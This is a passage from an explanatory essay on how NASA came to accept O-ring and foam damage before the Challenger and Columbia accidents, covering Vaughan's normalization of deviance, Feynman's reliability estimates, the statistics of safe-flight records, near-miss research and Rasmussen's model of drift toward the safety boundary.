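- *Mixed signals* were anomalies followed by signs that all was well. Engineers would find damage and trace it to a local cause, such as a piece of lint on an O-ring. They would correct the problem, and several flights would then come back clean.
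- *Weak signals* were hard to interpret or seemed unlikely to recur. The cold flight of January 1985 had stood on the launch pad through three nights of 19 to 20°F, which was extraordinary weather for Florida. Boisjoly recalled "no scramble to get temperature data", because nobody expected such a cold spell again.
- *Routine signals* were so frequent that people stopped seeing them as warnings. By mid-1985, inspectors were finding erosion after almost every flight. Engineers knew that the stronger leak check made erosion more likely, so they took the damage as evidence that they understood the joint.

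These categories explain why people stayed calm, but they fit some of the evidence badly. Thiokol's warning to Marshall about low temperature, and the tests that followed, suggest that its engineers saw the cold flight as more than a freak event. The nozzle ring that never sealed in April 1985 was not routine either. Vaughan also attributes the group's confidence partly to its belief in the second O-ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on in 1982. She calls the whole history "an incremental descent into poor judgment" and does not defend the group's reasoning.

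### Trade-offs as normal engineering

The group never stopped flying to find out what was wrong. A series of precedents does not explain this, and Vaughan attributes it to the *culture of production*, her term for the beliefs about good work that engineers brought from their profession and that NASA reinforced. Engineers train for jobs in which money and time are short, so they expect to trade cost and schedule against safety and to settle for a design that is good enough. Most NASA managers had also trained as engineers, so the two groups thought more alike than the Commission assumed.

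NASA made three demands on the engineers and managers. The first was for rigorous numerical proof, a standard it had kept from the Apollo moon program. The second was to keep down costs and meet the schedule, because NASA had won Congress's support for the shuttle by promising it would largely pay for itself, for example by carrying commercial satellites. The third was to follow procedure, which took more and more time as NASA handed work to contractors and the government tightened its oversight of agencies.

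Vaughan argues that these demands together meant an engineer's unease was not enough to justify stopping flights for more tests as long as the numbers supported flying. Following every procedure also reassured people that they had done all they could for safety, even though they did not fully understand why the joint behaved as it did.

A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that parachutes had taken up far more of each day than O-rings. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings." The project's chief engineer told her that anyone who wanted a redesign had to show that the joint was unsafe to fly, and could not recall anyone making that case.

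Cost had also limited the evidence that the group could review. To save money, Marshall had tested the boosters mostly as complete motors, with little testing of separate parts. Hardy later thought the tests had been too few and too mild. According to *The Challenger Accident*, he also thought that testing so late had committed NASA to one joint design. The limited testing supports Vaughan's account, because a decision to save money years earlier had left the engineers with little data that could have counted against flying.

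NASA did not always put the schedule first, though. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay over another problem, and the flight just before Challenger had been postponed seven times. NASA delayed flights for faults that people recognized as dangerous, but it did not usually do so for faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

### Why nobody outside the group intervened

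NASA had several ways to catch a group that was fooling itself. Its readiness reviews had four levels, and reviewers from outside the group were supposed to attack the engineers' reasoning. It also had its own safety staff and an outside safety panel. Vaughan attributes the failure of these checks to structural secrecy.

At the lowest level of review, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued about them for a day. Each level passed a shorter version to the next, and Vaughan found that by the top review the material had shrunk to two pages, covered in ten minutes. The shorter versions left out contradictory data and doubts. For example, the briefing on the cold flight of January 1985 went from 18 pages to one and lost its finding about temperature. Senior officials had a whole shuttle to review, with 60 million parts by Vaughan's count, and could not have read everything, so information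 was lost without anyone having to hide it.

Shorter briefings were part of the problem, but reviewers also depended on the booster group for data. They could challenge an analysis but had no competing one of their own. NASA's safety staff got their funding and authority from the agency whose work they were checking. The outside panel was more independent, but it inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

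The August 1985 briefing is the hardest case for structural secrecy to explain, because headquarters heard about all the O-ring damage so far and still let the shuttle fly. The concept can explain this only if it covers how officials judge information as well as what information reaches them, and Vaughan defines it that way. The officials knew about the damage, but the people who knew the joint best also told them it was safe to keep flying.

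### The teleconference reconsidered

When Vaughan combined the accounts of all 34 people on the call, she was surprised to find that the same three causes had influenced the decision on the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers had set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before it began fueling the shuttle, since draining the tank would be expensive. To meet it, they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. Some charts came from earlier presentations that had recommended launching. Marshall's managers quickly found inconsistencies and attacked them, as they would have at any review.

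The engineers' case for waiting rested mostly on observation and experience, so it fell short of NASA's usual standard of proof, which was meant to prevent unsafe launches. Vaughan thinks that standard was wrong for the occasion. She accepts demanding strict numerical proof from people who want to launch, but thinks informed hunches should be enough when conditions are new and the people who know the hardware best want to wait. This is a strong point, and it does not depend on the rest of her theory.

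The distance between the participants also contributed to the decision to launch. While Thiokol's managers and engineers talked among themselves in Utah, people in Alabama and Florida expected them to come back and confirm that the launch was off. According to Vaughan, the top Marshall decision-maker on the call was already listing the people to telephone to cancel it. The engineers in Utah did not know this, and when they stayed silent at the end, listeners elsewhere did not know that they still objected. NASA and Thiokol never brought everyone together afterwards to compare recollections, so many participants first learned these things from Vaughan's draft.

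### Mistake or misconduct

Vaughan concludes that the launch was a mistake and that nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Some of her best evidence is that NASA could have launched that afternoon instead, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. She argues that managers who thought the morning launch unsafe would have waited a few hours. This is persuasive, though the afternoon would still have been colder than the engineers' limit of 53°F. She also refutes a rumor that NASA had to launch so that the crew could speak to President Reagan during his State of the Union address. NASA allowed no outside communication with crews in their first 48 hours in orbit.

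Vaughan's claim that managers broke no rules is less secure. She points out that the Commission used "waive" to mean ignore, while a waiver at NASA was a signed document that recorded an exception after extra review. In her reading, a launch constraint also served to guarantee that review and did not by itself stop a flight. The Commission's anger at Mulloy's waivers was therefore partly a misunderstanding. But filling in the right form did not satisfy Marshall's written conditions for lifting a constraint. People can therefore follow the waiver procedure and still use it to get around a rule.

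McDonald's warning that night about the motors' qualified temperatures also fits poorly with Vaughan's account. She can reply that Mulloy believed his own narrower reading of the limit, but McDonald had told him directly that he was about to break a technical limit, so it is hard to say that he didn't see the departure.

Boisjoly also objected that Vaughan's account made the participants "sound like puppets." When she sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only he objected to its argument. She reports that he felt stripped of his capacity to act, and she herself calls the explanation deterministic. The others' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because blaming the organization puts less blame on almost everyone who took part.

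Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald had worked in the same culture and still argued against the launch, so the culture did not dictate what everyone thought. But it seems to have limited what they thought they could do next. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure."

Other critics reject "acceptable risk" as a defense. NASA chose this joint and kept using it after flights had given strong clues that it was dangerous, so these critics blame NASA's risk assessment more than the difficulty of a new technology. They think no procedure could justify exposing five astronauts and two civilians to that risk in a vehicle without an escape system.

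Vaughan places much of the responsibility higher up. She blames senior officials for promising an impossible number of flights and for putting civilians aboard to make the shuttle look safe. Congress and the White House had cut the money that the promises required. She accepts that punishing managers can be appropriate, but thinks it is not enough, because their successors will face the same pressures.

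Much of this dispute comes from treating mistake and misconduct as the only possibilities. Vaughan has good evidence that the managers did not think they were gambling. But they could be sincere and still careless, and they had the July 1985 warning about the nozzle joint, a formal statement that the backup could not be relied on, and the advice of Thiokol's engineers. Negligence describes their conduct better than calculated wrongdoing or blameless error. Vaughan's theory explains how a whole group could become negligent without noticing.

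### Columbia

Foam struck Columbia's wing at about 500 miles an hour, 81.7 seconds after the shuttle's final launch. Engineers saw the strike on film and asked for detailed pictures of the orbiter from military satellites. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that managers turned them down. The managers had too little data to judge the damage, but they classed it as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that workers could repair the tiles after landing. Sixteen days after launch, in February 2003, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the orbiter broke up.

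Soon afterwards the shuttle program's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and said he doubted that foam could have been the cause, because it had hit shuttles before. "We were comfortable with it," he said. NASA's former manager of the boosters sent Vaughan an email with the subject line "Déjà Vu All Over Again!"

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that the pattern had returned, finding few differences between the organizational causes of the Challenger and Columbia accidents. In both cases, engineers and managers had accepted an anomaly that the design did not allow, schedule and budget pressure had discouraged a proper study of it, and the safety staff had lacked the independence to intervene. The Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the systemic causes of Challenger. NASA employees seem to have recognized the pattern too. In Columbia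 Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls a woman at a NASA lunch who burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

Vaughan lists many changes that NASA made after 1986. The managers responsible for the launch decision moved to other jobs or retired early. NASA began to track trends in anomalies, let engineers attend every level of the readiness reviews, and gave astronauts a part in the final approval. The Commission had also asked for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office, but each center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director and drew its funding from the activities it was supposed to check. Other improvements faded or ended with later budget cuts.

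NASA made much the same error before the Columbia accident as before Challenger, although the people and the faulty part were different. This is good evidence against blaming a few bad managers. Vaughan had warned in her 1996 book that replacing people would not prevent another accident, and that NASA was again under the economic strain that preceded Challenger.

The Board's findings are not an independent test of her theory, however. Its members knew her work and called her to testify. She then joined the staff, wrote a chapter of the report, and pressed for it to give organizational causes the same weight as technical ones. So the investigators were looking for the causes she had already described. They may well have been right to, but their agreement is weaker evidence for her theory than agreement from people who had never read her book.

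Columbia also fits Vaughan's account of Challenger imperfectly. The booster engineers had at least calculated how much erosion a ring could survive, and for years they had agreed with their managers. NASA had never done a proper hazard analysis of the foam, and during the flight managers refused a request from worried engineers. This is closer to the Commission's account, in which managers overrode engineers, than to Vaughan's, in which they agreed.

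The Challenger and Columbia accidents are evidence of a structural cause at NASA, but they do not show how much each part of the structure contributed. Tight budgets, specialized departments and long reporting lines are common in large organizations, as Vaughan stresses, and NASA had all of them during the 87 safe flights between the two accidents.

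## What a run without disaster proves, and how people read it

Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, and people at NASA and Thiokol treated that record as a reason to fly again. It was a weak reason, because a run that short can rule out only a very high risk. The O-ring damage that inspectors found after some of the flights was stronger evidence against flying. In experiments, people tend to take comfort from lucky escapes and discount rare dangers they have not yet met, which may help explain why the record seemed reassuring.

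### What 24 safe flights could show

Suppose that every flight has the same chance, p, of ending in disaster, and that flights do not affect one another. The chance of n safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To set an upper limit on p, statisticians ask how high it could be before such a good run would be surprising, which by convention often means a chance of less than 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

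p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n flights pass without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n once n reaches 20 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 24 flights the bound is about 12 percent, so the flight record alone could not rule out a design that fails about once in nine flights.

The bound is not a best guess, and nobody at NASA thought the risk was that high. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, Feynman reported estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

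Feynman also looked at the failure rates of other rockets. The official responsible for range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that special care with parts and inspection might bring the figure just below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two boosters, so the risk per shuttle flight was double these figures. The table shows how likely 24 safe flights would have been under each assumption.

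| Chance of disaster per flight | Who or what suggested it | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | Two boosters as reliable as a typical mature rocket | 38% |
| 1 in 50 | Two boosters built and inspected with special care | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | NASA's working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA's managers | 99.98% |

The 24 safe flights were 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. Someone undecided between the two figures should therefore have moved from 50 percent confidence in the managers' figure to 56 percent. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the engineers' figure should still have been 88 percent sure. The undecided person would have needed about 290 safe flights in a row to become 95 percent confident in the managers' figure. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 safe flights, or one every day for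 some 820 years.

Failures are far more informative than successes. A loss on a single flight is 1,000 times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000, so the loss of Challenger easily outweighed the 24 earlier successes as evidence of the risk. Columbia was the second shuttle lost in 113 flights, a rate of about 1 in 57.

These calculations assume that the risk is constant and the flights are independent, and the shuttle program did not meet either condition very well. Thiokol had changed the putty, workers had raised the leak-check pressure, and some launches were much colder than others. Twenty-four flights with joints at 53°F or warmer provide no direct evidence about a launch at 28°F. If the risk is rising, the next flight is more dangerous than the average earlier flight, even if all the earlier ones succeeded. Flights that share a batch of rubber or a spell of mild weather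 partly repeat the same test, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

Counting joints instead of flights does not lower the upper bound on the risk per flight. Each shuttle flew with six field joints, so 24 flights gave 144 successes, and the formula gives an upper bound of about 2 percent per joint. But every launch needed all six joints to hold, and six risks of 2 percent combine to the same 12 percent per flight.

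### What the damage added

A count of disasters leaves out most of what engineers can learn from a flight. Feynman pointed out that if the managers' estimate of the risk were correct, almost all of NASA's flights would be perfect. If the risk were much higher, difficulties and near failures would appear within a reasonable number of flights, and NASA had already seen both.

A near miss can be much stronger evidence of danger than an undamaged flight is of safety. Suppose an engineer does not know whether a joint is sound or fragile. Hot gas damages a sound joint on 1 percent of flights and a fragile one on 30 percent, and in either case one damaged flight in ten ends in disaster. A flight that returns damaged but safe is 30 times as likely with a fragile joint as with a sound one, while an undamaged flight is only about 1.4 times as likely with a sound joint as with a fragile one. The engineer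 would need about ten undamaged flights to offset the evidence from one near miss, even though all eleven flights returned safely.

Surviving the damage does support a different claim, that damage is rarely fatal. NASA's managers relied on this claim, and they were right that each safe return counted in its favor, but the support was slight. Inspectors had found field-joint damage on seven flights before Challenger's last, and all seven had returned safely. With n = 7, the formula gives an upper bound of 35 percent, so the record was consistent with one in three damaged flights ending in disaster.

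Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in laboratory tests. Feynman thought this was a strange use of the engineering term. A safety factor is extra strength that designers add in case a load is heavier than expected or a part has a hidden flaw. If engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load without damage, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so Feynman considered erosion "a clue that something was wrong."

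When a ring has lost a third of its radius, the remaining two-thirds is a useful margin only if something limits how much the next flight will burn away. Thiokol's evidence for a limit was its mathematical model of erosion, which Feynman examined closely. The model assumed that the depth of erosion varied as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring, an exponent found by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice as high as the line and others half as high. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would therefore not have been surprising, and that alone would cut a safety factor of three to one and a half. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes in the putty. Blow-by also showed that a ring could fail to seal without being burned through.

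Feynman used past failures of the shuttle's main engines to estimate the risk of future ones. In about 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands, the engines had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of the failures came in the first half of that time, so the engineers were evidently fixing problems. But Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance of a surprise was roughly 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known faults that engineers had not fixed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center put the total risk from the engines at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

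### The flights left off the graph

The damage record also contained a warning about cold weather, which participants in the prelaunch teleconference mostly missed. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley explained why in a 1989 introduction, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*. The teleconference discussion drew on the seven flights with damaged field joints. The coldest of the seven had the most damage, but the warmest had the second most, and the points form a rough U on a graph of damage against temperature. Some participants concluded that the flight history contained no evidence of a temperature effect.

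The graph omitted the flights without damage because people thought they would add no information. But a graph of only the damaged flights can show whether damage was worse in the cold, not whether it was more frequent. That requires comparing the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights. The four coldest, at 63°F and below, all had damaged field joints, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. The pattern is hard to dismiss, although that figure overstates the evidence a little because the 63°F cutoff was chosen after looking at the data.

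The participants' reading of the graph depended on a single O-ring. If the warmest damaged flight had had one damaged ring instead of two, the U would have disappeared and only the coldest flight would have stood out. Cherry suggests asking students what people would have concluded in that case.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then estimated the danger. They used logistic regression to fit a curve for how the chance of damage changes with temperature, and combined it with an assessment of how damage could make a joint fail. At 31°F, the launch temperature they used, they put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 percent or more. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent, which is still 2,000 times the managers' estimate of the risk for the whole shuttle.

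These estimates have three weaknesses. The coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, so the statisticians had to extend the curve 22 degrees below the data. No field joint had failed completely before Challenger's last flight, so estimating the risk of disaster from earlier damage required assumptions about the joint. The statisticians also worked after the accident, when they already knew to look at temperature. Their paper is therefore better evidence that cold raised the risk than of exactly how much, though NASA did not need an exact figure to wait for a warmer day.

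### When surviving an anomaly is good evidence

If every anomaly grounded a vehicle, experimental vehicles would hardly ever fly. Feynman accepted that a harmless anomaly could be reassuring, but only if engineers fully understood it. He gave a more practical test in discussing cracks in turbine blades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft engines, counted any crack as a failure. It was considering allowing for the time a small crack takes to grow before the blade breaks, but only where engineers used known models, stayed within a known range of experience, and had tested the materials thoroughly.

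Under those conditions, a cracked blade's survival is good evidence. Engineers know what makes the crack grow, and they can check whether it grew as fast as they predicted. They also know that the next flight will keep the blade within conditions they have tested. The O-rings met neither requirement in January 1986, since the engineers could not predict the erosion and the launch was far colder than any before it.

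Blades in the main engines' high-pressure fuel pump did not meet the requirements either, and Feynman described how NASA gradually relaxed its rule for them. Originally, NASA would certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice that long without failure. Then inspectors found cracks in blades that had run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that time the new limit. When critics objected that this dropped the factor of two, NASA's defenders pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. Half of that was 1,900 seconds, so they could present the 1,375-second limit as cautious.

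Feynman found three mistakes in this argument. It relied on one good turbine, although two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. It required only the same running time instead of twice as much. It also treated 1,375 seconds, when inspectors found a crack, as the time the crack began. Inspectors had last seen uncracked blades at 1,100 seconds, and later tests produced cracks at 1,150.

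People at NASA proposed counting a blade as failed only if it broke completely. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. They argued that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights, and Feynman conceded that this might be true. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades without a blade breaking. But three successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent, so the argument needed a tested theory of how the cracks grew.

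NASA handled its flight software much better. An independent group tested each new program as a customer would and tried to make it fail. If the group found an error at that stage, NASA treated it as very serious and studied how it had arisen, even though it had done no harm. This had happened only about six times. NASA judged the software by its test results and did not relax the tests because earlier flights had gone well, though some managers had recently suggested doing so to save money. Feynman saw no sign there of people "gradually fooling" themselves. The people responsible for the computers' sensors were less strict, and were still using one kind of temperature sensor 18 months after it had begun to fail.

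After the accident, advisers to NASA tried to turn these habits into a general method. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* distinguishes "psychological" confidence, which is a good feeling about one's own competence, from "engineering" confidence, which follows from evidence by fixed rules. It recommends that engineers imagine thousands of future launches, ask what fraction would end in the loss of the vehicle, and draw a curve showing how likely each fraction is, given everything they know. A wide curve means they know little. Anyone who wanted to dismiss a fault as an "acceptable" risk would first have to show in numbers that the evidence was good enough. On such a curve, 24 safe flights would have done little to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 100,000, however much they raised morale.

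### How people judge near misses

People's sense of danger can differ from what the evidence supports in this way. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success in one version, a near miss in another, and failure in a third. People rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, but rated the manager who failed quite differently. The NASA employees and contractors made the same mistake as the students.

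Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In a computer exercise, students planned the daily operations of a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged, and their pay depended on the results. In one experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but only some read an extra paragraph about near misses (Dillon and Tinsley, online supplement). People with the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

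The participants felt safer while giving much the same probability of failure. It is reasonable to lower one's estimate of that probability when a vehicle keeps surviving, but this may not explain their response. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from quick association and the probability from deliberate calculation. If they are right, an organization could have an accurate risk estimate on file and still behave as if the danger had passed.

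A near miss can make people bolder or more careful, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, but became more careful after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for several hazards, including hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. On PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, the researchers call the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city could be either, since people could conclude that the city is safe or that it was lucky.

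The phrase "safety factor of three" presented O-ring erosion as evidence of resilience. Feynman compared the erosion to a crack in a bridge, which presented the same facts as evidence of vulnerability. This suggests that an easy precaution is to state in near-miss reports what would have happened with slightly worse luck. It will not always work, because engineers who already think the hardware is tough may reject the description.

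Expertise does not seem to help much. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about earlier near misses made people less likely to protect themselves. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

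All of these near-miss experiments come from the same small team. The researchers decided in advance that chance had prevented the disaster, so they could call the participants' relief a mistake. The engineers at Thiokol had to work out whether the O-rings had survived through luck or toughness, and a safe flight is some evidence of toughness. The participants also made their choices alone and in a short time, while the booster group argued about O-rings for years. The experiments therefore support the part of Vaughan's account in which people take comfort from a harmless anomaly, but they don't test how a group turns that comfort into an official standard.

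The wider tendency to judge a decision by its result, which psychologists call *outcome bias*, has firmer support. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with only 20 people, who rated the same medical decision more favorably when the patient did well. A 2023 replication with 692 people found the same effect. This is reassuring because only 55 percent of 274 results from social and behavioral science papers of 2009 to 2018 held up when researchers tried to replicate them.

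Outcome bias also appears among professionals with a great deal at stake. NBA coaches change their starting players more often after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, although winning or losing by a point or so is almost the same evidence of a team's quality. The entry *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat this finding, which succeeded. Coaches may be responding partly to fans and owners, who also care about results, but managers of hazardous systems face similar pressure from owners and the public.

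### Rare dangers learned from experience

A dangerous system often shows no sign of danger, not even a near miss, so people can judge it only by a series of uneventful days. The most relevant experiments compare people who read the odds of a gamble with people who have to learn them from experience.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Israel to make a set of choices between two gambles. Half read a description of each gamble with its probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press produced one outcome from that button's gamble, and these students could press as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money.

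One problem resembled the choice between paying for safety and taking a chance. The students could lose 3 points for certain or accept a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience leads people to give rare outcomes too little weight. Only 25 students faced each version of each problem, but five of the six differences were statistically significant.

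Much of the explanation is that small samples often miss rare outcomes. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. An outcome with a 10 percent chance has a 48 percent chance of not appearing in seven tries. Hertwig and colleagues found that 78 percent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. This happens even when the sampling is unbiased. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent outcome, they should see it twice on average, but about 392 of them will see it once or never, and about 323 will see it three times or more. Most of the people who see it less often than expected cannot know that their experience is misleading.

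Real disasters are rarer than the rarest outcome in the experiment, which had a probability of 2.5 percent, so people are even less likely to experience one. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, 79 percent of programs would complete 24 flights without a loss, as the table above shows, and their staff would have no direct experience of the danger.

Researchers have disagreed about whether unrepresentative samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when they decide from experience. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the samples were the cause, which would mean people were responding sensibly to what they had seen. Barron and Ursino discuss this challenge in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) and argue that people also underweight rare events for other reasons.

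The best evidence on this dispute comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, in which Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average difference between description and experience was 9.7 percentage points, far smaller than the 36 points in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and close to zero when both options were risky. Small samples were the largest cause. In 36 percent of the trials where people decided when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome. But a smaller difference remained even when researchers almost eliminated sampling error, so Fox and Hadar were mostly but not entirely right.

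Delaying a launch has fairly predictable consequences, while launching carries a small chance of catastrophe. The decision therefore resembles a choice between a safe option and a risky one, where the difference was largest. Wulff and colleagues also found that in such choices the difference grew as the rare event became rarer. It shrank somewhat with practice, but offering people money for good decisions did not reduce it.

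How to prevent accidents depends partly on why people discount a danger. If they do so because their own sample is too small, they need a bigger one, such as the record of 2,900 rocket flights that Feynman consulted. If they discount it even when they know the odds, figures alone will not be enough. Some evidence supports this second, more worrying possibility. In experiments, people who knew they could either lose 1 point for certain or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 preferred the certain loss at first, but came to prefer the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. A written risk assessment may therefore lose its influence quickly once people have a few good results of their own.

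These are still gambles for small sums, made by people with no expertise in the subject and nobody to argue with. A shuttle engineer has drawings, test data and colleagues, and can reason about a failure without having seen one, as Boisjoly did on the night before the launch.

### What rocket makers learned from success and failure

If successes are poor evidence and people read them too generously, we would expect organizations to learn more from their failures. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, tested this with records of orbital rocket launches from 1957 to 2004. They compared how an organization's past failures and past successes affected its chance of succeeding on the next launch, and found that organizations learned more from failures. Knowledge gained from success was also lost more quickly than knowledge gained from failure, according to the University of Colorado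 Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

The finding is plausible, but the usual statistical method for this kind of research has a serious fault. Researchers count an organization's successes and failures up to each date and test whether the two totals predict the next result. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which lists Madsen and Desai among the users of this method, applied it to random data where no learning was possible and still found strong signs of learning from failure.

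Dividing a random series into stretches that each end with a failure shows why. Within a stretch, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of successes climbs, and the failure comes when the success count is at its highest. Successes therefore seem to lead to failure. Then the failure count goes up by one and a new stretch of successes begins, so the failure seems to have improved performance. The method finds this pattern in any such series, whether or not the organization learned anything. The running totals also violate an assumption behind standard significance tests, so chance results look significant too often.

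*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* then examined more than 111,000 liver transplants at American hospitals. The usual method made centers seem to learn from patients' deaths, but it found an effect about twice as large in random data. A sounder method tested whether a death within a day of surgery made the next transplant at the same center safer. The next patient was instead more likely to die within a day, by 0.7 percentage points on a base of about 1 percent. This is a narrow test, because a hospital might take months to learn from a death and change its practice. These findings do not refute the rocket research, since Madsen and Desai may have used statistical controls that reduce the problem, but they make its result much less certain than it first appears.

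Another limitation of the rocket data for studying normalization is that each launch is classified only by whether it failed, so a shuttle that returned with a burned O-ring counts as a success.

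## How pressure for efficiency moves work toward the safety boundary

A harmless anomaly can make people feel safer than they are, but they also need a reason to skip a check or spend less on maintenance. Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought they find that reason in ordinary work, where they keep looking for cheaper and easier ways to do their jobs and notice the savings much sooner than the loss of safety.

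### Three boundaries and two pulls

Rasmussen drew an organization's way of working as a position inside a space with three edges. Beyond the first, the organization loses so much money that it fails. Beyond the second, the work is more than its staff can bear. The third is the safety boundary. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applied this picture to hospitals and called the position the *operating point*.

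Two forces together move the operating point toward the safety boundary, even if nobody wants less safety. Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers find the easiest ways to do a job, which moves work away from overload. Rasmussen called these forces gradients. David Woods, another safety researcher, describes the pressure as "faster/better/cheaper", according to Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021). NASA used almost the same words as a slogan in the 1990s.

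The operating point also moves at random. Instructions never specify every detail of a job, so people adapt to circumstances. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian movement, the jitter of molecules in a gas. Alone, they would not shift the average, but people tend to repeat the ones that save time or money. Suppose a technician has to check twenty valves every night. One night an alarm interrupts the round after fifteen, and nothing bad happens, so on the next busy night, fifteen seems enough. When work is already near the boundary, the variation on an ordinary bad night can take it across.

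Safety campaigns can hold the operating point at some distance from the boundary, but only while they continue, because the pressures toward lower cost and less effort never stop. Rasmussen concluded that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end".

Since nobody can see exactly where the safety boundary is, organizations set a line short of it to mark what they will accept. In Cook and Rasmussen's version of the model, crossing this line without an accident is a near miss. People usually pull back afterwards, but they have learned that working beyond the line did no harm, and they may move it. Pressures to cut costs and workload bring work up to the line, and normalization moves the line closer to the safety boundary, so the same pressures can then push work further.

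Fear may slow drift somewhat, since the people closest to a hazard are often the first it would hurt. In a simulation of workplace safety by Lyneis and Madnick (2009), described in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, workers feel threatened when incidents become more common and follow the rules more closely, which makes incidents rarer. Lyneis and Madnick made this effect weak because earlier research had found that people discount harm that is rare, uncertain or delayed. They also made it strongest when incidents are frequent. If they are right, fear does the least to slow drift in organizations that rarely have incidents, where drift can go on longest.

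### How layers of protection wear away

A hazardous system with several layers of protection can lose one with no visible effect. Suppose a plant needs its protection ten times a year and has three independent layers that each fail once in 100 times. All three will fail together once in a million times, or about once in 100,000 years. If one layer stops working permanently, the average wait for an accident falls to 1,000 years, which is still too long for anyone who works there to notice the change. If a second layer stops working, the average wait falls to ten years. Even then, the plant has a 60 percent chance of going five years without an accident.

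Neglecting a layer of defence saves money in the next budget, so Rasmussen expected layered defences to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever the pressure to be cost-effective dominates. A plant can detect the loss of a layer by testing each one separately, but the tests also cost money and produce nothing to sell.

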